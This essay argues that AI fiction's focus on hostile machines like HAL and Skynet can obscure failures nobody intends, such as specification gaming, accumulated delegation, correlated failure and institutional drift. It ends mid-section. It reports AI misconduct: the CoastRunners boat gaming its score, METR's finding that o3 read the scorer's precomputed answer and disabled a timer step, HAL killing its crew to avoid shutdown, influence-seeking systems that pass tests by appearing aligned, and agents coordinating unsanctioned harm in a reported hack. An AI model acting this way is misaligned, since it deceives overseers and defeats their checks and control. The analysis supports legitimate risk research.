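# Villain-centered fiction and AI failures that have no villain

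## Malevolent machines and failures that nobody intends

Fiction about artificial intelligence often centres on one hostile mind. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spacecraft, finds out that two astronauts plan to disconnect it and sets about killing the crew. In a real case, American hospitals used a program to pick patients for extra care. Its designers had it predict how much each patient would cost, assuming that the expensive patients were the sick ones. It predicted costs well, as they had asked, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed the help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), and nothing in their study suggests that anyone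 intended it.

A diffuse failure is serious harm that arises from many systems, people or decisions, with no single agent intending it. Academic writing on AI describes many examples. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 papers on threats to whole societies or economies and concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. They catalogued the risks without judging how plausible they are, and their thirteen categories include AI systems that act against human interests, so the literature still covers hostile machines. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate catastrophes, and notes that when many AI systems interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to one of them.

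Four forms of diffuse failure matter most for the argument about fiction. They overlap, and a real disaster can easily involve more than one.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming happens when a system satisfies a goal as written while defeating the purpose behind it. In a textbook example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route rather than by finishing it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human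 players did.

The software had not malfunctioned. Because the targets came back, the boat could score from them any number of times, so circling was the better strategy for the score. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, uses the same boat to show that rewards for steps along the way can change which strategy is best, unless designers make them "potential-based". Roughly, that means adding points for ground gained and subtracting the same number for ground lost, so that a boat earns nothing overall by returning to where it started.

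Newer systems do this more ingeniously. In June 2025 METR, a group that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one of its tests, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast version of a small program. Instead, its code traced back through the running test to find the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the timer relied on. METR found that, when asked, such models could answer that this was not what the user wanted, which makes the behaviour hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding.

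Specification gaming fits the definition of diffuse failure least well, because a single program can do it. It still belongs with the others because the harm comes from a gap between what people measured and what they cared about, and an organisation can copy the same faulty measure into thousands of systems.

### Accumulated delegation

Accumulated delegation is the loss of human control through many separate decisions to let machines decide, each reasonable on its own. The losses compound: if an organisation makes 40 such decisions, and each transfers 5% of whatever humans still decide, humans keep 95% after the first, about 90% (95% of 95%) after the second, less than half after the fourteenth, and about 13% (0.95^40) after the fortieth.

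No single step looks dramatic, and the later steps look smaller than the early ones. The fortieth gives away less than 1% of what humans decided at the start. This calculation is simplified. It leaves out decisions that people take back, and it treats all decisions as equally important, although someone who keeps the most important 13% may still be in charge.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how often AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) completed assignments in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures. Working without human help, agents completed 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its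 researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the rise does not measure capability alone. That hardly matters for the question of delegation, which is about changes in what people hand over.

In the same report, one of the tasks the agents did best, with 79% success, was watching training runs for problems, which is itself a kind of oversight. The median researcher said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. People who feel that way will not easily reverse the decision to delegate. OpenAI is quickly delegating more of its research, for reasons that make sense at each step, though this doesn't show that its staff have lost control of that research. If a whole society did the same, the result could be what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and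 the state without any coordinated seizure of power.

### Correlated failure

In a correlated failure, many systems fail in the same way at once because they share a model, a supplier or data. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of the applicants they should accept. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is 0.05 to the power of 10, or about one in ten trillion, so someone wrongly rejected by one lender can apply to another. If all ten use the same model, they wrongly reject the same 5%, and one good applicant in twenty cannot borrow from any of them. An inspector who audited the lenders one at a time would find the same error rates in both cases.

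Each lender may have a good reason to buy the shared model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a common scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

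The same paper simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates. In a fuller simulation, where each firm had one post to fill, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the same favoured people received several offers and could choose. That some applicants benefit may be part of why nobody stops firms from relying on the same model.

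The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and how strongly errors correlate seems to depend on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested one older model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall in perfect step; human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3. The correlation between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini was 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared ten models on 62 tasks using a different measure of error, found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini (0.12) and a cluster of other models at 0.90. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" assumes a baseline for how much they ought to agree, and that a different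 baseline can change the verdict drastically. Because a difference in vendor is weak evidence that two models make independent mistakes, a buyer who wants independence has to test for it on the job in question.

Many copies of one model are the extreme case of correlated failure. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) write that near-identical agents "can fail as one". They point to the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had sanctioned, and few refused.

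### Institutional drift

Institutional drift, in which an organisation's practice moves away from its purpose without anyone deciding that it should, can happen without computers. The classic account is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In the cold that morning, rubber seals in a booster rocket had let hot gas through. The usual explanation was that managers at NASA, the US space agency, knew the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule.

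Vaughan went through the records and came to a different view. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the seals, but in 1981 it did. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again. When damage recurred on later flights, each safe return became evidence that it was tolerable, and the amount considered acceptable gradually grew. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their data fell short of the proof that NASA's review process required, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. In Vaughan's account, most of those involved were following rules that had gradually shifted along with the limit on acceptable damage.

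### Accident, misuse and structure

For years, analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person applies it to bad ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories leave out a great deal because both consider only the most immediate cause of harm. They proposed also considering structural risks, which come from incentives and arrangements that push even competent, well-meaning people towards risky choices. Their historical example is the First World War. On one contested reading, Europe's railways ran exactly as planned, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to cause the war.

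Their AI example is the crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

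AI laboratories may now face similar pressure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that as OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that this acceleration brought new dangers. Pachocki urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. An appeal to the whole industry makes most sense if one company slowing down alone would change little.

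Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from the older categories of accident and misuse by asking what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently. People who think about accidents or misuse look for the agent whose different behaviour would have prevented the harm, while people who think about structure expect that in many situations the risk would have stayed about the same.

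### The replacement question

The same counterfactual works as a test for stories: would the harm largely stop if someone removed or replaced one person or machine? This replacement question adapts an argument by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in 2019 that killing Hitler as a baby would probably not have mattered much, because another demagogue would have taken his place. The answer is yes for *2001*, where the killing ends once the surviving astronaut disconnects HAL. It is no for CoastRunners, because a different program trained on the same score would probably have learned to drive in the same circles. It is also no, though less obviously, for the ten lenders. They could replace their shared model, but a new shared model would make its own mistakes, and all ten would then reject a different group of good applicants. The answer for Challenger depends on how one explains the managers'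 decision. Vaughan's account implies that other managers in the same posts would also have launched, while anyone who thinks the managers gambled will say that better ones would have waited.

Many stories fall in between, with a villain who makes a bad system worse. For those, it is more useful to ask how much of the harm would stop if the villain were removed.

Critics of villain stories argue that audiences who have learned to look for a hostile machine will miss a failure that nobody intended. One reply, about storytelling, is that audiences need someone to blame, and a story without a villain will lose their interest. Another is that a machine like Skynet, the military network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, is roughly the right thing to fear. A third, political reply is that stories without villains excuse the people who build harmful systems and profit from them.

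## The charge that villain stories hide failures without a villain

The people who make this charge all believe that a hostile machine is a poor guide to what will probably go wrong with AI, but they disagree about much else. Some expect AI to end in catastrophe and think that films show the wrong one. Others think that talk of catastrophe is itself a distraction.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the charge one of its best-known statements. He began *What failure looks like* (2019) with the "stereotyped image" of an AI catastrophe: "a powerful, malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise" and soon overpowers everyone else. Christiano thought that failure would probably look different, and sketched two alternatives. Both assume that people fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its makers want.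 (In the comments below the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that they would manage it well enough to avoid catastrophe.)

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work, and software can do this far faster. If the campaigner instead wants to help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error is little use, because nothing the campaigner can measure soon enough will show whether the help worked. In Part I of the essay, Christiano argued that machine learning, in which software improves by keeping whatever scores well, will widen the gap between how well people can achieve these two kinds of goal.

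Institutions therefore aim at proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about. For example, the number of complaints and surveys of how safe people feel are reasonable proxies for safety, and at first the police can improve them by preventing crime. But a more powerful search for better scores also leads to other methods, such as hiding failures, discouraging complaints and making people feel safer than they are. People notice, choose better proxies and ban the worst tricks, which works for a while. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to repair, so they automate the repairs with software that has a measurable target of its own. In the end, millions of systems resist large-scale reform that would lower their scores.

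This is specification gaming spread across a society. The CoastRunners researchers could watch the boat on the screen, but people in Part I see only the score. Christiano added that a country which slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He also said that thoughtful people would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong, since incomes would keep rising for some time. Such a failure would be hard to film because there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

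The early steps are familiar from schools that teach to the test and companies that make their figures look better than they are. The argument depends on the last two steps, in which human repair stops working and reform meets resistance. Christiano supported those steps with reasoning but had no cases. OpenAI's agents now watch its training runs for problems, so machines already do some of the checking, but nobody has shown that people couldn't take that work back if they needed to.

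### Patterns that seek influence

Part II of the essay concerns systems that pursue goals. Training searches through a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because people give more responsibility to high-scoring systems. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a system that only tries to do its job.

Christiano said that he did not know how often this would happen. Influence-seekers could be common, because influence helps with many goals, while the goal that the designers intended is a narrow target. But training adjusts a system a little at a time, so the system may learn roughly the intended goal before it is capable of faking it. If training does produce influence-seekers, testing for good behaviour mostly selects for systems that appear to behave well. And once AI becomes more capable than its human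 supervisors, the tests have to rely on AI as well, which may have the same flaw.

For a long time such systems would behave well, because being useful earns them influence. Their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from a correlated failure of its machines. Christiano imagined a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack setting off a series of breakdowns, which would leave people sharing the world with powerful systems they could not get rid of. Or there might be no visible disaster, and military leaders would one day give an order and find that it had no effect.

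Part II is much closer to a villain story, and Christiano acknowledged in the comments that it "really is more like Terminator". Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, objected there that the essay's wording hid the robot armies in its scenarios. Even so, the answer to the replacement question is different here than for HAL, because switching off one influence-seeking system would leave the others running, and the training that produced it would keep producing more. Part II has hostile machines but no single villain, and only Part I describes harm that nobody intends.

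### Stories about people and stories about institutions

Christiano did not say where the stereotype came from. Tufekci blamed a wider habit of Hollywood writers. In *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones* (Scientific American, 2019), she distinguished psychological stories, which explain events through the characters' inner lives, from sociological ones, which explain them largely through the institutions, norms and incentives around the characters.

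Her main example of a sociological story was the early part of that television series, a fantasy about families fighting for a throne. The writers built the first season around Ned Stark and killed him at the end of it. The story could continue without him because he had never been the whole explanation for what was happening. Tufekci judges such stories by whether viewers can put themselves in the place of any character, including the bad ones, and imagine making similar choices. In the final season Daenerys, a queen who began by freeing slaves, burns a city that has already surrendered. Tufekci thought this could have been a riveting story about how power corrupts people who start with good intentions, but the showrunners explained it as a sudden impulse and bad heredity.

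Tufekci also wrote that the inability to understand and tell sociological stories is "one of the key reasons we're ..." to respond to digital technology and machine intelligence. Journalists write at length about the personalities of Mark Zuckerberg or Jeff Bezos, but she would not expect dramatically different results if someone else ran the same company with the same business model and the same weak regulation.

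Her evidence for this was her own experience of writing about technology, and at one point she softened the claim with "arguably". Her explanation of the habit also leaves cause and effect unclear. People tend to attribute other people's behaviour to character and their own to circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. If people do this whatever stories they see, studios may be catering to a bias they did not create, and changing the stories might change little. Her distinction between psychological and sociological stories also doesn't quite fit the charge, because a psychological story can do without a villain, and *Game of Thrones* had plenty of villains even at its most sociological.

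### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) tells a story about AI of the kind Tufekci had asked for. According to the paper, most AI risk scenarios involve a fairly sudden loss of control, through a jump in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal. It argues that humans could permanently lose their influence without either.

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
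2. Two forces keep them that way. Explicit alignment is what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the fact that these institutions need human work and thought. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and you have money because somebody needs your work. Nobody in the chain has to care whether you get your coffee.
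3. If AI does the work, both forces weaken. A strike means little to an employer who doesn't need the strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or to listen to them.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying. Repairs can backfire too: if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
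6. If all these institutions drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Implicit alignment matters most to this argument and is the hardest part to test, since, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen it missing. The nearest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income rather than taxes and can therefore ignore their citizens more. But even these states need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, so they have lost only part of their dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues also note that labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60% for over a century. By that measure, the change they fear had not started when they wrote.

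Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people wouldn't notice and stop. Firms and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and the early stages may feel like prosperity, with humans growing richer while they decide less and less. The argument fails if voters would act while their votes still counted.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks, whereas Christiano's scenarios start with systems that do not try to do what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if researchers solve alignment, because he expects people to voluntarily hand AI more and more power. He adds that faster and more dramatic disasters could come first.

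### Sudden and slow catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways an AI catastrophe could happen. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact until society can no longer absorb shocks, and then a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which society never recovers. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

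Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, describes four problems, any one of which a society might survive. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

This story has many wrongdoers, including criminals and people who engineer pathogens, but removing any one of them would not prevent the collapse. A slow catastrophe can therefore involve wrongdoing without having a single culprit. A sudden catastrophe can also happen without malice. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, a superintelligent AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people, without hating them, because they might switch it off and because it can turn their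 bodies into paperclips. The answer to the replacement question is still clearly yes, because without that machine the killing stops. Critics of the "Terminator scenario" can have any of three separate questions in mind: whether a disaster is slow, whether anyone means harm, and whether one agent is to blame.

### What companies and governments do with AI

Isabella Hermann argued in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) that science fiction is human drama for a human audience, so writers give machines human qualities, and often a will of their own. In her view, people who read these stories literally, as forecasts, worry about humanoid robots and conscious machines and overlook how companies and governments use AI to score, nudge and watch them.

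Hermann borrowed the term "sociotechnical blindness" from the researchers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who use it for the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. This belief leaves out the choices people make when they design a system. In the case of the hospital program that passed over sick Black patients, somebody decided that it should predict cost.

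Government surveillance of citizens is usually deliberate. In Hermann's account, then, the robot often distracts people from a company or an official with a motive, so her argument fits poorly with the case for stories without villains. She also doesn't ask for different films. She cites a reading of HAL as a metaphor for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame "human error" instead. On that reading, *2001* is already a film about a failing institution.

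Part of Hermann's case is weaker now than it was in 2021, when she could treat a machine acting on its own account as a fantasy well beyond the technology. Since the Hugging Face hack, it is harder to argue that rogue machines are a distraction because they aren't real. Scoring and surveillance are still as worrying as they were then.

Nicholas Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, made a similar complaint in October, soon after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Many of Grossman's examples involve people trusting AI too much. He writes that the American military relied on it too heavily when choosing targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He also cites testimony from Israeli officers that they felt morally absolved when a machine chose the target. He grants that existential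 risk deserves some attention, but thinks apocalyptic fantasies help people who oppose the proven ways of dealing with disruptive technology. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further and traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction.

Christiano and Kulveit would not accept that, because they want people to worry about a different catastrophe, while Grossman wants people to spend less time on catastrophe altogether. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis offers a way to join the two positions, since the harms Grossman lists could be the early part of the catastrophe. That works only if such harms pile up faster than societies repair them, and a scandal over a bombed school, for example, might lead an army to change its rules.

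### Handing over decisions on purpose

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about a loss of control that could happen without a hostile machine. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning is that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less, and if AI prevents disasters better than any official, keeping the official in charge leads to more deaths.

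Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions, even if that made the decisions worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said much the same.

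Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its story. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said companies might need to slow down or stop in some areas, such as letting AI develop its successors without adequate human supervision.

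Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible for one decision at a time but harder to apply to thousands of them. Screening benefit claims, drafting a regulation and advising a minister on which bill to support are all tasks, and a government could delegate every one of them to AI without anybody proposing that AI should govern. The distinction does not provide a way to tell when this accumulated delegation amounts to governing.

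Some people in the industry seem to expect AI to take over from humans without wanting it to. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls the expectation that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience in October that people share it because they think it inevitable, not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone building AI at a large laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by a (hopefully benevolent) AI and called it "not my preferred outcome". One anonymous employee is weak evidence, but if the people building a technology bring about a future that few of them wanted, looking for a villain will explain little about how it happened.

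The dispute partly undercuts the charge, because executives, reporters and at least one state governor were openly discussing a gradual handover. Decades of killer-robot stories had not made the idea unthinkable. Castro's article quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, not that robots will kill them.

In another respect, the dispute supports Tufekci's argument, because reporters covered it as a clash between chief executives. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quoted Amodei's complaint that his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". If he is right, replacing him with one of his critics would change little.

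### Three claims that need different evidence

The charge combines three claims, none of which follows from the others: writers and studios favour villains when they tell stories about AI, audiences learn from those stories what to fear, and diffuse failure matters at least as much as the dangers the stories show.

Showing that writers and studios favour villains requires choosing films and series by a rule fixed in advance, defining what makes an AI a villain, counting the villains, and giving more weight to what more people watched. A list of famous examples isn't enough, and famous AIs aren't all villains. Hermann cites a 2019 survey in which the German Informatics Society asked people to name the best-known AIs in science fiction. The leaders included the Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the talking car KITT, the android Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny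 from *I, Robot*. Only the Terminator and Smith are villains, and in the second *Terminator* film a Terminator protects the hero. All six are characters, so the survey is more consistent with people remembering AIs that have a personality than with people remembering AIs that have bad intentions.

We need surveys and experiments to learn what audiences take from villain stories. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies, says that when the group first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". This is evidence of the images editors chose, but readers may have ignored them. Even a reader who comes to fear robots may still notice other dangers. A frightening film might make people warier of AI in general,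 including its slow failures. To support the charge, researchers would have to find that villain stories draw attention away from failures without a villain.

Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, raised a version of this worry that applies to any vivid story: readers may think the danger it describes is the main or only one. A good film about gradual disempowerment could give viewers the same impression.

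Whether diffuse failure matters as much as a hostile machine depends on how likely each is, how bad it would be and how much good extra attention would do. Facts about films cannot show that it does. Christiano, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how slow failures could become catastrophic. They did not measure those dangers against the danger of a takeover, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so very precisely.

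The charge succeeds only if all three claims are true. If studios favour villains and audiences learn from these stories, but hostile AI is the main danger, then audiences have learned the right lesson. If diffuse failure is the main danger but people get their fears from work and the news, then villain stories are harmless entertainment. Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely, and treats them as independent, should give the charge about a 51% chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

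## The reply that stories need someone to blame

Even if studios favour hostile machines and audiences learn from them what to fear, a screenwriter could reply that no other kind of story works. On this view, people make sense of harm by looking for whoever caused it. Personification, or presenting a system or process as a character with intentions, would then follow from how people think, and a writer who dropped the villain would lose the audience.

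Psychologists have good evidence that people readily see agents and intentions behind events. This doesn't show that a story needs a villain, because that is a claim about writing that the best-known experiments did not test.

### A villain made of cardboard

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College, filmed two cardboard triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), they showed the film, which was about two and a half minutes long, to 34 women students and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometric terms, but even she eventually called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, nearly always people (two students saw birds). Of these, 19 told a connected story, and one of them called the large triangle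 "the villain".

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 35 (97%) used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. Two thought the other shapes had provoked it by teasing, but Heider and Simmel noted that viewers tended to describe the triangle as a bully even when their own story gave it an excuse.

The result has held up. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a test done about 75 years later with 32 new videos. The 66 participants again saw characters with social lives, though how much they did so varied by person and by video.

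Both tests favor the reply, because the researchers designed their films to look like fights, chases and other social scenes. When Heider and Simmel ran their film backwards for 44 more students, all but two still saw human actions, but they no longer agreed on the story. In one version the large triangle was a prisoner whom the others had come to kill, and in another it was a man struggling with Evil and Fate. So the choice of villain depended on how the shapes moved, and many diffuse failures, such as ten lenders rejecting the same good applicants, give viewers no such movement to interpret.

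### Blame for side effects

The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In the first, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment, replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment, and goes ahead. The second version replaces "harm" with "help". Knobe (2003) reported in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* that 82% of those who read the first version said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

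In a second experiment, 42 people read a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill without caring what happens to them. 77% said he acted intentionally when the order harmed the soldiers, compared with 30% when it helped them. Across both experiments, people rated the harmful character 4.8 out of 6 for blame, on average, and the helpful one 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Knobe's finding, both successful. One, a large 2018 project, found a bigger effect, with the average answers about harm and help 1.75 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's data.

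But Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, wrote 16 new scenarios, gave each to 26 Iranian students, and found Knobe's pattern in none of them. A gap as wide as Knobe's would be hard to miss even with groups of 26, so small samples probably don't explain the failure. The new scenarios or the different population might, but Rasouli Manesh changed both at once, so we can't separate their effects. The result is still a reason to doubt that people everywhere read intention into harm in the same way.

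If the effect is real for most audiences, it helps the screenwriter less than it seems to. The chairman doesn't want to harm anything, but he knows about the harm and doesn't care, and that was enough for most of Knobe's participants. A writer who needs someone to blame can therefore use an indifferent executive instead of a murderous computer. The chairman also knew what would happen, whereas in many diffuse failures nobody does. Nothing suggests that the designers of the hospital program foresaw that it would pass over sick Black patients, and Knobe's experiments don't show how people judge a harm that nobody foresaw.

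Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) propose that people judge right and wrong with a template of two minds, an agent who acts intentionally and a victim who suffers. People who see only one tend to infer the other, a process called dyadic completion. On this theory, people who hear that sick patients missed out on care will start looking for a racist programmer.

This gives the reply its best psychological support, since diffuse failures have plenty of victims. But it also causes a problem for the reply, because if audiences fill in a missing agent themselves, a writer doesn't have to supply one. They may fill in the wrong one, however, so a writer who wants to show a failure without a culprit has to deal with that suspicion, for example by letting the audience suspect somebody and then showing that a replacement would have done the same.

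### The comfort of an enemy

People may also want enemies. Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010), in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*, argued that people exaggerate their enemies' influence to make up for feeling little control over their surroundings. In the first of their four studies, they reminded participants of dangers in the outside world. Those who generally felt little control over their lives then credited an enemy with more influence.

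The anthropologist Ernest Becker proposed the idea in 1969. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* explains that having an enemy people can define, analyse and perhaps defeat is less frightening than accepting that their well-being depends largely on things beyond their control.

If that is right, villain stories about AI should appeal most to people who feel that humans are losing control of the technology. Skynet is terrifying, but it has a location and a plan, and a small group of heroes can fight it, whereas gradual disempowerment offers nobody to fight. This prediction is a guess, though, because Sullivan and colleagues measured how much influence people attribute to enemies, not which films they will pay to see. Someone who gets comfort from an enemy may still enjoy a story that has none, just as people who like happy endings also go to tragedies.

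### Threats that lack a moustache

An editor at the Los Angeles Times asked Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, why people weren't more alarmed about global warming. In *If only gay sex caused global warming*, Gilbert (2006) answered that the human brain evolved to respond to four features of a threat, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks.

- The threat is intentional. People are obsessed with what other people are up to, so they worried more about anthrax, which killed roughly nobody in a normal year, than about influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million. Global warming, as Gilbert put it, "lacks a mustache".
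- It is immoral. People act when something insults or disgusts them, and no society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry.
- It is imminent. People duck a baseball within milliseconds but are much worse at dodging something due in fifty years.
- It is sudden. If a refrigerator's hum rose in pitch over several weeks, nobody in the house would notice.

Three days after the essay appeared, a reader sent it to a mailing list on existential risks, where its relevance is easy to see. HAL means to kill the crew, betrays people who trusted it, and acts immediately and with little warning. Accumulated delegation has none of these four features. Each decision is reasonable and disgusts nobody, and the loss lies in the future and comes gradually.

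Gilbert's argument is persuasive, but he tested none of it. In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a post on his Random House blog, he wrote that he might never have consciously thought about the question before the editor called, and that the answers then "came quickly". His main comparison, between terrorism and global warming, can't separate the effects of the four features because terrorism has all of them and global warming has none.

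The Covid-19 pandemic better separates the effect of having a villain from the effect of a danger being close and fast. A virus has no intentions, yet in early 2020 governments closed schools and borders within weeks. Some people looked for a culprit in a laboratory or a foreign government, but governments didn't wait for one before acting. A close, fast danger can apparently get a strong response without a villain. Writers can therefore also leave out the villain and speed up the failure. Correlated failures suit this approach well because many systems can break on the same morning.

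### One person's story or the whole trend

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar spent years studying how television news affects whom viewers hold responsible. He divided news reports into two types. Episodic reports follow a particular person or event, such as a family that has lost its income, while thematic reports describe trends and background, usually with statistics. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic reports to a telephoto lens and thematic reports to a wide-angle lens.

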